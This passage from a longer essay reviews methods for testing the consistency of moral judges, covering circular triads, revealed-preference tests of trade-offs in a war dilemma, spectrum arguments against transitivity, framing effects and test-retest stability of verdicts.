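R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, a manual page for a statistical program, includes Kendall and Babington Smith's own example of a dog choosing between six foods. The dog produced five circular triads out of a possible eight, a coefficient of 0.375. A note beside the example reads "moderate consistency", but random choices would also produce five circular triads on average, a quarter of the 20 triads that six foods make. If the dog had chosen meat over apple instead of the reverse, only one circular triad would have remained.

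The number of cycles is therefore a poor guide to the number of mistakes. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives a starker case, in which somebody chooses between pairs of options numbered 0 to 101 and always prefers the higher number, with one exception. Choosing 0 over 2 would create one cycle, while choosing 0 over 101 would create 100. A better measure is the smallest number of moral verdicts that one would have to reverse to remove every cycle, because at least that many must be wrong. This gives the rater a minimum error rate of one in six, and a judge with the dog's pattern would have a minimum of two in 15.

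The coefficient also overstates the consistency of judges who rank long lists. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) analyzes the case where options are evenly spaced in quality and the judge makes more mistakes on close ones. The expected number of circular triads then grows in proportion to the number of options, n, while the maximum grows in proportion to n³. The same judge, no more accurate on any comparison, would therefore score closer to 1 with 20 options than with five. Most of the cycles involve options close together in rank, where a mistake usually matters least.

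Some evidence suggests that cycles reflect the person as well as the options. Hendel (1977), in *Intransitivity on paired-comparisons instruments*, gave 634 high school and college students questionnaires about jobs, partners and food, each with 190 comparisons. The number of cycles was related to characteristics of the respondents but also differed between the three topics, so a tester should compare judges only on the same options. *Measurements of Rationality* found that people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, made more transitive choices when the options were abstract, but found no such relation when the options were concrete. Both studies measured preferences rather than moral judgments, and moral cases are usually concrete.

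### Why one cycle is weak evidence

People often choose differently when they face the same options again, which can make transitive rankings look cyclic. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a student who keeps offering his adviser pairs of meeting places. She always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching, so her ranking is transitive on any given day. But she teaches in three different buildings, and overall she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time.

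Someone who always has some transitive ranking, but not always the same one, can't produce just any pattern of choices. If P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y, then for any three options

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

The adviser's choices just satisfy this "triangle inequality", since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another student's adviser chooses the first place over the second 90 percent of the time, the second over the third 90 percent of the time, and the first over the third 70 percent of the time. No mixture of transitive rankings could produce his choices, even though they look more orderly, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1.

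Regenwetter and colleagues applied this kind of test to 107 data sets on people's preferences. Twelve fell outside the permitted range, but only four did so by a statistically significant margin, about what chance would produce. They also reconsidered a famous 1969 experiment in which the psychologist Amos Tversky had eight students choose between each pair of gambles 20 times and concluded that some had cyclical preferences. A later reanalysis found that only one of his violations was statistically significant.

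Researchers still disagree about this. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals predictably violated a weaker, probabilistic form of transitivity, though the adviser violates it too. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputes the assumption that people draw a ranking at random for each choice. This research concerns preferences, so it can't establish how often moral rankings are cyclical.

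A moral judge also has less excuse than the adviser. The nearest meeting place changes from day to day, but which project is better doesn't depend on whether the rater is thinking about severity or numbers that day. Her cycle still shows that at least one verdict was wrong, provided that "better than" is transitive and each pair has a better option. But it is only weak evidence that she holds a cyclical view, since she may have slipped or wavered. To find out, the tester can ask her about each pair several times, with other questions in between, and see whether the same cycle recurs.

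### Trade-offs when the numbers change

Many moral decisions are about how much of one good thing to give up for another. To check whether such trade-offs are consistent, economists can use a test they developed for shoppers. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she considers the first at least as good. Her purchases at different prices and incomes reveal more of these comparisons. Under the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), if a chain of her choices shows that she ranks x at least as high as y, no choice may show that she ranks y strictly above x.

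Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues applied this test to moral judgment in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022). In their dilemma, country A is certain to win a long war against country B. A can keep fighting with conventional weapons, which kills soldiers from both sides, or bomb B's cities, which kills civilians but ends the war sooner, or do some of each. Subjects choose the combination of soldier and civilian deaths that feels morally right to them.

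Suppose our rater chooses to kill 3 million civilians to save all 6 million soldiers at risk in one scenario, or two soldiers per civilian. In another, she refuses to kill 2 million civilians to save 7 million soldiers, or three and a half per civilian. Her first choice implies that 3 million civilian deaths are no worse than 6 million soldiers' deaths. Presumably 2 million civilian deaths are less bad than 3 million, and 6 million soldiers' deaths are less bad than 7 million. So her first choice commits her to preferring 2 million civilian deaths to 7 million soldiers' deaths, which contradicts her second choice.

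Guzmán and colleagues gave 21 such scenarios to 1,745 American adults recruited online and paid a dollar each. Between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 of them. Each scenario offered two to seven options. Six offered only the two extremes of bombing nobody or killing enough civilians to save every soldier.

Every subject went through the 21 scenarios twice. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other version, either the civilians had supported the war (for 845 subjects) or the soldiers had volunteered (for 900). The researchers call these versions frames, but they differ in more than wording, since consent is morally relevant. A judge may change her trade-offs between versions without contradicting herself, so the researchers applied the axiom to each version separately.

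They compared the subjects with several kinds of simulated choosers. Some chose at random. Others took their answer to each scenario from a different, randomly chosen subject, so they responded to the numbers as people did on average but had no ranking of their own. A third kind copied subjects with no violations, except for one random slip. These are the results for the baseline version, where the maximum was 152 violations:

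| Choosers | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Subjects who made compromises | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Random choosers | About 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Choosers with answers from different subjects | About 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Consistent choosers with one slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |

In the other two versions, 77 or 78 percent of subjects had no violations. Some of them passed trivially, because someone who gives the same extreme answer 21 times can't violate the axiom, and 367 subjects did this in both versions. More impressively, about 70 percent of subjects chose a compromise at least once, killing some civilians to save some soldiers, and most of them had no violations either.

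The subjects' choices also changed in sensible ways. They saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers. In the baseline version, they gave civilians' lives an average weight of 0.61 and soldiers' lives 0.39. The civilians' weight fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war and rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. Sixty-nine percent of subjects never shifted protection toward people who had consented to the war, relative to the baseline version. Fewer than 1 percent of the simulated choosers met this standard.

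### What consistent trade-offs show

Guzmán and colleagues infer that people have a "moral trade-off system" that works outside awareness, ranks all conceivable outcomes, and picks the highest-ranking one available. They call this ranking a rightness function. They argue that conscious reasoning could not do this, since the scenarios involve 29 different outcomes and avoiding contradictions by reasoning would require keeping track of up to 435 comparisons. They also claim that no inflexible rule could produce compromises that satisfy the axiom.

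That last claim is mistaken. Suppose a subject always picks the middle option on the list and, when two are in the middle, the one that saves more soldiers. In all 21 scenarios, this subject chooses the same option as someone who multiplies the number of civilians spared by the number of soldiers saved and picks the largest product, with a slight preference for soldiers to break ties. The person who multiplies has a single ranking and never violates the axiom, so the subject who picks the middle never violates it either. The subjects can't all have been doing this, because on average they responded to the number of soldiers each civilian death would save. But a perfect score doesn't show that an individual weighed anything.

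The study's main target was a theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene. He holds that in dilemmas like these, an alarm-like emotional response against harming people competes with deliberate reasoning about how to save the most lives. Greene and Fiery Cushman had suggested, while calling the idea speculative, that this response is an absolute demand that people can't weigh against other values. If so, no compromise should feel right. Greene replied that his theory doesn't deny that people can make compromise judgments, and allows them to respond to changing numbers.

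Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer in *Reply to Greene* that he missed their central point, which is that people's compromises were consistent with one another. Choices can respond to the numbers without being consistent, as the simulated choosers with a median of 45 violations show. They add that the work Greene cites, on how people integrate emotion with an assessment of consequences, never discusses compromises and is too vague to predict them. They are right that Greene's theory did not predict the result. But because the theory leaves open how people combine the two influences, it is also compatible with consistent compromises, so the evidence counts mostly against the idea of absolute demands. Greene wrote in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that the theory gets much right but needs revision.

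The axiom permits a lot of moral disagreement, which matters more to someone testing judges. A subject who never bombs anyone passes, and so does one who always kills as many civilians as it takes to save every soldier. People who value a civilian's life at one, two or three soldiers' lives pass if they stick to their rate. Someone who wanted as many people as possible to die could also pass. Bombing nobody always leads to at least as many deaths as any other option, so this person could give the same 21 answers as someone who thinks it is always wrong to bomb civilians. In Estrada (2022), *The World According to GARP*, a university press release, Cosmides says that a rightness function represents a person's own preferences. Passing the test shows that the person applied those preferences consistently.

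Failing the test isn't conclusive either, because the researchers had to assume that subjects always prefer to save more lives and that their trade-offs have a certain regular shape. They accept that the test can misclassify a consistent person who doesn't fit these assumptions. They also defined outcomes by how many people survive, so sparing 2 million civilians counts as the same outcome whether 2 million or 6 million were in danger. Someone who cares about the number of deaths might well treat these cases differently.

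### Whether "better than" must be transitive

Some philosophers deny that moral rankings have to be transitive. Stuart Rachels, in *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than* (1998), and Larry Temkin, in *A Continuum Argument for Intransitivity* (1996), developed what philosophers now call the spectrum argument. In Temkin's version, four claims that each seem plausible can't all be true:

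1. However bad a pain is and however long it lasts, it is better to suffer it than a pain that is only slightly less intense but lasts much longer.
2. A series of such slight reductions leads from excruciating torture to the mild discomfort of a hangnail.
3. It is better to have the mild discomfort for a whole life, however long, than to suffer two years of torture.
4. "Better than" is transitive.

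A series of pains begins with two years of torture at an intensity of 100, and each step lowers the intensity by one point and doubles the duration. By the first claim, each pain is better than the next. After 99 steps, the intensity is 1 and the pain lasts about 10³⁰ years. If "better than" is transitive, the two years of torture are better than this very long mild discomfort, but by the third claim they are worse. Rachels concludes that transitivity is false, while Temkin treats this as a serious possibility with troubling consequences.

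Giving up any of the other claims avoids the problem. Someone who rejects the first has to accept that, somewhere in the series, a slight reduction in intensity is worth any amount of extra time in pain, which seems arbitrary wherever the point falls. Someone who adds up suffering over time may reject the third and accept that mild discomfort is worse than torture if it lasts long enough. The second claim looks the safest, although a change in intensity that seems slight could cross an important threshold, such as the point at which pain makes it impossible to think about anything else.

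John Broome, in *Weighing Lives* (2004), replies that transitivity belongs to the logic of the word "better". "Better than" is a comparative, like "taller than", and all comparatives are transitive. If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cem, then Ann is taller than Cem. On this view, the spectrum argument can only show that one of our intuitions is wrong, probably one about enormous numbers. Broome thinks we have no reason to trust those intuitions, and few people have any idea what 10³⁰ years of a hangnail would be like.

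Temkin replies that the comparison with height may beg the question. Ann's height doesn't depend on whom we compare her with, but what matters morally about an option may depend on what we compare it with. Duration may matter most when we compare two similar pains, but perhaps only intensity matters when we compare torture with a hangnail. If so, an option has no fixed amount of goodness, and there is no reason to expect transitivity. Broome could say that a relation like this isn't betterness. They would then disagree about whether an option's goodness depends on the alternatives, and consistency tests can't settle that.

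Our rater's cycle resembles a short spectrum. She preferred restoring sight to 20 people over saving one life, curing 1,000 people of migraines over restoring sight to 20, and saving one life over curing 1,000 people of migraines. She may think that larger numbers can make up for a moderate difference in severity but not for an extreme one. If transitivity holds, at least one of her verdicts is wrong, but if Temkin is right, all three may be right. The tester can at least find out whether she is following such a view by asking her to predict where her cycles will appear in a new set of projects. If she has a principled reason for the cycles, she should be able to predict them, and they should recur when she repeats the test. A careless judge's cycles will appear in unpredictable places.

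### Options that are hard to compare

Ruth Chang's work on hard comparisons, including *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), raises a different problem. Suppose that the charity must choose between protecting a forest and funding a hospice, and the rater, after careful thought, judges neither better. If they were exactly equally good, any small improvement to one would make it better than the other. But if the charity could protect one extra acre of the forest, she still wouldn't think the forest better than the hospice. So the two were not exactly equal. Some philosophers conclude that such options can't be compared. Broome thinks that it is vague which is better. Chang argues that they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equally good.

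A test that forces a choice can turn this reasonable view into a cycle. The rater ranks the larger forest above the smaller one. Forced to choose, she then picks the smaller forest over the hospice, and later the hospice over the larger forest. Regenwetter and colleagues make the related complaint that experiments on preferences usually don't let people say they are indifferent. The war dilemma has the same weakness, since the axiom treats every choice as a ranking, even if the subject thought several options equally defensible.

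Allowing the answer "neither is better" solves this, as long as the tester doesn't treat it as "equally good". That would make the rater's views on the hospice and the two forests contradictory again, because the larger forest would have to be exactly as good as the smaller one. The tester should look for cycles only among the pairs in which the rater called one option better. A rater who answers "neither" every time will never produce a cycle, so the tester should also report how many pairs each rater ranked.

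## Resistance to reframing

Ranking tests compare several options, but a judge can also contradict herself about a single act if a tester describes it to her in two ways. Our rater did this with Carl and the shark, breaking the requirement that descriptions giving the same morally relevant facts receive the same verdict. In Demaree-Cotton's example, someone who thinks it wrong to turn a runaway trolley onto one person to save five is committed to the same verdict if she hears the story in a Scottish accent.

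A judge resists reframing to the extent that she gives the same verdict on equivalent descriptions of a case. To measure this, the tester first needs pairs of descriptions that really are equivalent.

### Which differences are irrelevant

Researchers have changed each of the features below, and a judge whose verdict shifted could offer some defence for each shift. They have also changed the order in which people read the cases.

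| What changes | Example | Why it might matter after all |
|---|---|---|
| Gains or losses | 200 of 600 people "saved", or 400 who "die" | The wording may hint at what the speaker recommends |
| Viewpoint | "You" turn the trolley, or John does | People know more about their own motives and abilities than about John's |
| The moral word | Is the act "wrong", "forbidden" or "blameworthy"? | The words differ in meaning |
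| The form of the question | Choose between two options, or rate each alone | Seeing both options adds a comparison |

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known pair of reframed problems in 1981. Experts expect a disease to kill 600 people, and officials can adopt one of two programs. Some participants choose between programs A and B, and others between C and D.

| | Sure outcome | Gamble |
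|---|---|---|
| In terms of people saved | A: 200 people will be saved | B: a 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, and a 2/3 chance that nobody will |
| In terms of deaths | C: 400 people will die | D: a 1/3 chance that nobody will die, and a 2/3 chance that all 600 will |

Subtracting the number saved from 600 turns A into C and B into D. Yet 72 percent of participants favored A and only 22 percent favored C.

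To build such a pair, a tester has to match the outcomes one by one. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) required the positive and negative versions of a case to have the same expected value (the average result weighted by probability). Matching expected values catches arithmetic mistakes but can't establish that two options are equivalent. A and B also have the same expected value, 200 people saved, but a judge may reasonably prefer certainty to a gamble.

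Arithmetic also cannot settle which differences between descriptions are morally irrelevant. A tester who sees no moral difference between killing and letting die could pair a case of each and mark down every judge who thinks the difference matters, even though those judges have not contradicted themselves. McDonald and colleagues therefore limit the argument to factors that both sides of a dispute agree are irrelevant.

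Researchers disagree about which changes to a scenario are morally irrelevant. In an experiment by Nadelhoffer and Feltz, 65 percent of participants thought it permissible to turn the trolley when the story put them at the switch, and 90 percent when it put a man called John there. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong treats the identity of the person as irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton is highly sceptical, because participants can infer a great deal about their own intentions, emotions and competence at the switch but know none of this about John. A tester can avoid the dispute by writing both versions about strangers.

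The disease problem is open to a similar objection. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean at least 200, and might just as naturally take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Someone who read both sentences this way could choose A over B and D over C, the common pattern, without contradicting herself. The tester can prevent this by writing "200 people will be saved and 400 will not". It is harder to remove the hints in a speaker's choice of words. For example, a doctor who mentions only the survival rate seems to be recommending the operation. McDonald and colleagues reply that such objections need checking case by case, and that a change of verdict still shows unreliability when two descriptions really are equivalent.

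The question people are asked matters as well as the description of the case. Tversky and Kahneman asked which program people would favor, and someone who thinks both programs permissible can favor either without moral error. Demaree-Cotton left the disease problem out of her analysis because it asks for a choice instead of a moral evaluation. Questions that ask for an evaluation can use different moral words. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, gave people 15 cases and asked whether the acts were "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". *It's not right but it's permitted* reports that the choice of term had a small but significant effect, accounting for about 2 percent of the variation. Even a large effect would prove little about consistency, since an act can be wrong without being blameworthy if the person could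 not have known the harm it would do.

Someone who only wants good judgments, rather than a test of moral competence, can try to keep framing out of the cases. *Moral judgment reloaded* presents a standard set of dilemmas and reports that people lean toward doing nothing when the question contains the word "kill" and toward acting when it contains "save". The set therefore uses both words in every description and neither in the question. For example, one question is about throwing an injured person out of an overloaded aircraft to keep everyone else in the air.

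### How much the wording matters

McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, in which researchers had described the same moral options in terms of gains or losses. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was d = 0.50, meaning that the groups' average answers differed by half a standard deviation. If opinion is otherwise evenly split, this corresponds to roughly 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other favoring an option. Tversky and Kahneman's 72 and 22 percent correspond to a value well above 1, so the effect in their famous example is much larger than average.

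The published experiments probably exaggerate the effect. Small experiments with weak results were scarce, and many results lay almost exactly at the conventional threshold of statistical significance, which suggests that journals or researchers had filtered them. A method called trim-and-fill corrects for this by adding hypothetical missing results until large and small effects are balanced around the average. Adding 93 such results lowered the estimate to d = 0.22 (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28), which corresponds to about 54 percent against 46. The correction assumes that the missing results exist but were never published. Small studies could also have found larger effects because they used more striking cases, in which case 0.22 is too low.

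The average also depends heavily on the disease problem. Of the 243 results that the team sorted by type of case, 116 came from the original problem and 91 from modified versions with, for example, a different catastrophe or number of lives. The original averaged 0.55 and everything else averaged 0.46. Since the modified versions averaged about the same as the original, the other 36 results must have averaged much less, perhaps around 0.3 before any correction for publication bias. Because only those 36 results came from other problems, the evidence for most kinds of moral case is thin.

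Some studies of other cases found little effect. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* tested 1,040 people on the trolley dilemma and found no significant difference in their choices. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found effects of wording and order, but these were not always large and did not always appear. The size of the effect didn't depend significantly on whether participants were students, whether they answered online, or whether lives were at stake.

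### Scoring one judge

None of these averages gives an individual a score. The gap between two groups is only the minimum share of people who would switch answers between framings. If a share p of one group and a share q of the other accept the act, the maximum is the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. For the disease problem, the minimum is 50 percent and the maximum is 94 percent.

Even an exact share of contradictory pairs wouldn't show how the contradictions are distributed among raters, a question Demaree-Cotton raises. Suppose 100 raters each judge ten pairs, and 20 percent of all the pairs contain a contradiction. Every rater might contradict herself on two pairs, or 20 raters might contradict themselves on all ten and the others on none. A company could solve its problem by dismissing 20 people in the second case, but dismissing anyone would be useless in the first. Comparing groups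 can't distinguish the two cases.

So the same person has to judge both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of moral framing effect this way and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. They said that all earlier research on moral framing had compared separate groups, but McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, found 19 articles with studies that showed each person both versions. Their average effect was d = 0.67, which can't be compared with the 0.50 above because it is the average change in people's judgments divided by the standard deviation of those changes.

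*Fallible but improvable* (2026) shows how to turn such answers into a score. In its main experiment, 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. The two ratings in a pair could differ by 0 to 5 points, and the five differences were added to give each person an inconsistency score from 0 to 25. The ratings differed in 62 percent of pairs, but the average score was only 5.16, or about 1.7 points for each pair that differed. Many of these people may have reached the same verdict on both cases in a pair, but with different degrees of confidence.

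Participants then judged the cases again. Inconsistency scores fell by 23 percent on average for those who saw the cases one at a time, as before, and by 38 percent for those who saw each pair together on one screen. They fell by 48 percent for a third group, who saw the pairs together and also had to say whether their original answers were consistent, but the difference from the second group was not statistically significant. Across all three groups, 46 percent of the inconsistent pairs became fully consistent, 30 percent didn't change and 7 percent became less consistent, and some participants recognized a contradiction but didn't resolve it.

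A tester should therefore keep the first answers separate from the revised ones. First answers show how much the description affects a judge who hasn't noticed the reframing. Revised answers show whether she fixes a contradiction once she sees it, but she can do this by copying her earlier rating without thinking about which rating was right.

The tester also needs a baseline, because people change their answers even when the description stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), people answered the same questions twice, 6 to 8 days apart, and between 8 and 20 percent of them, depending on the dilemma, switched sides of the scale. If a rater contradicts herself on 20 percent of reworded pairs and on 15 percent of exact repeats, the wording accounts for only about a quarter of her contradictions on the reworded pairs.

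### Changing the form of the question

Tests of wording usually ask the same question about two descriptions, but Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, changed the question and kept the description. They described a fictional cancer and nine pairs of treatment programs. In each pair, one program saved a larger share of patients and the other spared patients an unpleasant symptom, such as migraines or mouth sores. Participants chose which program was more ethical to fund.

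Suppose program X saves 50 percent of patients and leaves them with mouth sores, while program Y saves 45 percent and prevents the sores. When the researchers ask a rater to choose, she picks Y. In another task, called matching, they leave Y's survival rate blank and ask how high it would have to be for the two programs to be equally ethical. She writes 48 percent. But Y saves only 45, so this answer implies that X is better, which reverses her ranking. A third task asked participants to rate each program from −4 to +4, and its results were close to those of the choice task.

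Among 149 online participants who each did one task, those who did the matching task favored the more effective program in 85 percent of pairs, compared with 60 percent for those who chose or rated. The researchers then had 138 students do the matching task and one of the others, at least 13 days apart. The students favored the more effective program 59 percent of the time when matching and 44 percent when choosing or rating. Depending on the pair of programs, 24 to 33 percent of answers reversed in the predicted direction and 13 to 22 percent in the opposite direction. Overall, about 45 percent of the students' rankings reversed, compared with the roughly 51 percent expected if their answers to the two tasks had been unrelated.

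This poor result may have causes other than confused ethics. Part of it is probably ordinary change over two weeks. The matching task is also unfamiliar, and 102 of the 251 people recruited for the online experiment failed a comprehension check. Anyone who copies the survival rate of one program into the blank for the other also counts as favoring the more effective program. In the example, writing 50 for Y implies that 45 is too low. Some people may copy the number because they think only survival matters, and others because it is the easiest thing to write.

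Rankings can also depend on whether people see the options together. In another experiment by Lemli and Landy, with 126 participants, people who saw two programs side by side rated the more effective one as more ethical, while those who saw them one at a time rated them about the same. *Moral preference reversals*, which reports six experiments with 719 people, found a reversal in judgments of killing. When people rated the acts separately, killing one person directly to save many seemed worse than killing one indirectly to save a few. When they rated the acts together, it seemed better, including in an experiment where the same people rated them both ways.

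If the merits of each act are fixed, a judge contradicts herself when she ranks two acts one way after seeing them separately and the other way after seeing them together. But the number of lives saved is hard to judge in isolation, and a second number gives her something to compare it with. If she reverses her ranking after seeing both, she may have learned something. It would be more worrying if she went back to her old ranking when the comparison was gone.

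### From framing effects to unreliability

Sinnott-Armstrong uses framing effects to attack moral intuitionism, the view that we can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. His argument, as Demaree-Cotton sets it out, runs as follows:

1. If we form moral intuitions under conditions that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, we need support from other beliefs before we are justified in holding them.
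2. Wherever framing effects influence moral intuitions, the intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing effects influence moral intuitions in many situations.
4. We ought to know that they do.
5. So in those situations, we are not justified in relying on moral intuitions alone.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but thinks the second is too strong, because almost any way of forming beliefs, including eyesight, sometimes goes wrong. An intuition is unreliable only if it is sufficiently likely that a change of frame alone would have reversed it. The third premise then has to be that this likelihood is high enough in many circumstances, and she argues that Sinnott-Armstrong never showed this.

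Demaree-Cotton makes her own estimate of the chance that a random participant's verdict depended on the frame by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. In the example with John, the figures were 90 and 65 percent, so she puts that chance at 25 percent and the chance that the verdict didn't depend on the frame at 75. Across some 30 statistically significant effects, most of them order effects, the average chance that a verdict didn't depend on the frame was 80 percent. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45 percent probability of error is too high for a belief to be justified. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80 percent is probably good enough for initial justification, which later evidence could overturn, though she admits that her intuition about this is not strong.

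McDonald and colleagues object that Demaree-Cotton missed many published studies, and that the difference between two groups is not the chance that a person's verdict depends on the frame. They are right about the second point. If 90 percent of people give a verdict under one frame and 65 percent give it under another, the share who would switch could be anywhere from 25 to 45 percent. Her figure of 80 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of verdicts that would survive a change of frame.

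A verdict that stays the same when the frame changes can still be wrong. If 20 percent of pairs contain contradictions, the counting argument from Carl's case puts the error rate between 10 and 90 percent. That range undermines Demaree-Cotton's defence of intuition, but it is also a problem for Sinnott-Armstrong. To prove an error rate of at least 45 percent from contradictions alone, he would need people to contradict themselves on 90 percent of pairs, and framing effects are much smaller than that.

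He could respond that outside the laboratory several frames may affect a verdict at once. If three frames each had an independent 20 percent chance of mattering, the chance that at least one did would be 49 percent. Demaree-Cotton considers this objection but says that, to her knowledge, nobody had directly studied how such frames interact. Even 49 percent wouldn't prove that nearly half of verdicts are wrong, since people may still reach the right verdict under most frames. A better reply, from McDonald and colleagues, is that the acceptable amount of unreliability depends on the stakes, so an error rate that is harmless in a questionnaire may be intolerable when a mistake could break up a family.

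Demaree-Cotton also doubts that the results apply to moral intuitions in general. Experimenters mostly use strange dilemmas on which people have weak opinions, and research outside ethics has found smaller framing effects, or none, where people hold strong attitudes. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau says that no rewording would shake his belief that it is wrong to torture a child. He is surely right, but nearly everyone would get a perfect score on a test made up of such cases. To distinguish between people, a test must include cases on which they are unsure, so its scores will exaggerate how often they waver in ordinary life.

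Another reply to Demaree-Cotton, Andow's *Reliable but not home free?* (2016), grants that verdicts may be fairly stable but argues that framing still affects how strong our intuitions are, and that this alone is a problem for moral philosophy. Someone might call an act wrong under two descriptions but feel sure of it under only one. This matters in reflective equilibrium because, if a person revises her principles to fit the judgments she feels surest of, the wording of the cases can influence her principles without ever reversing a verdict. A test that records only "permissible" or "wrong" would miss these changes in strength. A rating scale would detect them but would also record trivial variation, so the tester should report changes of verdict and changes of strength separately.

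Intuitions about which features of a case matter morally may be less sensitive to framing than verdicts on the act. Andow (2018) tested this in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* and found the results too weak for a strong defence of intuitionism, but enough to shift the burden of proof to those who say that intuitions about relevance are also too sensitive to framing.

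### Whether resistance is a trait

A framing test is useful for choosing judges only if people who resist one set of frames also tend to resist others. Among Lemli and Landy's 138 students, those who did better on a six-question test of analytic thinking reversed less often in the predicted direction (r = −.25), and those who put more faith in intuition did so more often (r = .18). These correlations account for about 6 and 3 percent of the variation. Students who said that being moral was important to their identity were no less prone to reversals than the others.

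These correlations concern susceptibility to one particular bias rather than consistency as a whole, and a judge could avoid that bias and still be erratic. Lemli and Landy subtracted reversals in the unexpected direction from reversals in the expected one, so a student with four of each would score zero, the same as a student who never reversed a ranking. They got similar results when they ignored the unexpected reversals, but that score still treats a student with many reversals, all in the unexpected direction, as consistent.

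Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that even high levels of academic expertise did not appear to reduce framing effects. Based on research on preferences, Demaree-Cotton suspects that particular characteristics protect people against some frames but not others, and that nobody is completely immune. McDonald and colleagues consider it an open question whether people who are susceptible to one type of frame are also susceptible to the rest.

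A direct test would give each judge many pairs, split them at random into halves, and check whether the judges who contradicted themselves most on one half also did so on the other. It would then check whether consistency carries over between types of frame, for example whether scores on gains and losses predict scores on matching and choosing. Distinguishing a judge who contradicts herself on 10 percent of pairs from one who does so on 20 percent takes around 100 pairs from each, if the gap is to be about twice its standard error. *Fallible but improvable* used five pairs, which is enough to compare groups of several hundred people but far too few to choose between two raters.

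## Giving the same verdict on a later day

Repeat agreement is the share of cases on which a judge gives the same verdict when asked again later. A judge who gives the same verdict under every reframing may still answer differently next week. Because a repeat test keeps the wording the same, the tester doesn't have to argue, as in a framing test, that a change in the description is morally irrelevant. The judge also can't attribute a changed verdict to the wording. The main difficulty with the test is that she can still say she has thought again and found a better answer.

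### Memory and luck

A judge who remembers her first answer can repeat it without judging the case again, which makes her look more consistent than she is. A longer gap weakens the memory but also gives her more time to change her mind for good reasons. Researchers often wait a week or two and disguise the repeated cases. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, for example, changed the characters' names between sessions.

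She will also match some of her earlier answers by luck, just as a rater can agree with a principle by luck. If our rater calls 80 percent of cases wrong in each session, even unrelated answers would match on 68 percent of cases. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

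If a judge gives the same verdict both times on 84 percent of cases, and chance alone would produce 68 percent agreement, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa is undefined for a judge who judges every act to be wrong both times, because her observed and chance agreement are both 100 percent and the formula gives 0/0.

### Dilemmas a week apart

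In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, which supplied the baseline for reframing tests, 288 participants rated six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not"). On average, 49 percent of ratings changed within about a week and 14 percent switched sides. The switches averaged 3.6 points, so most were larger than a small shift around the midpoint. Participants could also answer "neither", which makes it harder to explain a switch as a free choice between two permissible options. If the two verdicts in each switch contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, so at least 7 percent of all verdicts were wrong.

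Of the participants, 46 percent never switched sides, 33 percent switched on one dilemma and 16 percent on two. If everyone had had a 14 percent chance of switching on each dilemma, the figures would have been about 40, 40 and 16 percent. So there is little sign that a few erratic people caused most of the changes, although six dilemmas are too few to tell steady individuals from erratic ones.

Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, tested whether people who are more utilitarian than others stay that way. In their first study, 122 adults gave yes-or-no verdicts on five dilemmas and judged them again at least eight days later. The correlation between people's average answers in the two sessions was .66. Two further studies, with 130 and 327 adults, used 32 judgments in eight contexts known to affect how utilitarian people's answers are. People kept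 their relative standing, and the researchers described consistency as nearly perfect when they combined many decisions.

This is good evidence that people have lasting moral leanings, but weak evidence that their particular verdicts last. Someone who approves of only the first two of five acts one week and only the next two the following week has the same average both times, though she has reversed four of her five verdicts. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also found a correlation of .66 and treated this as a replication, but theirs was an average of the correlations for single dilemmas. The other .66 came from averages of five answers, and averaging cancels some of the noise, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. A company can rely on a rater's total over many cases to learn whether she leans utilitarian, but if it uses each of her verdicts as a training example, it needs to know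 whether the individual verdicts are stable.

Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's answers to dilemmas about killing one person to save five were about as stable as their answers to two questionnaires about general moral views, even though the dilemmas are designed to be hard.

### Who gets the kidney

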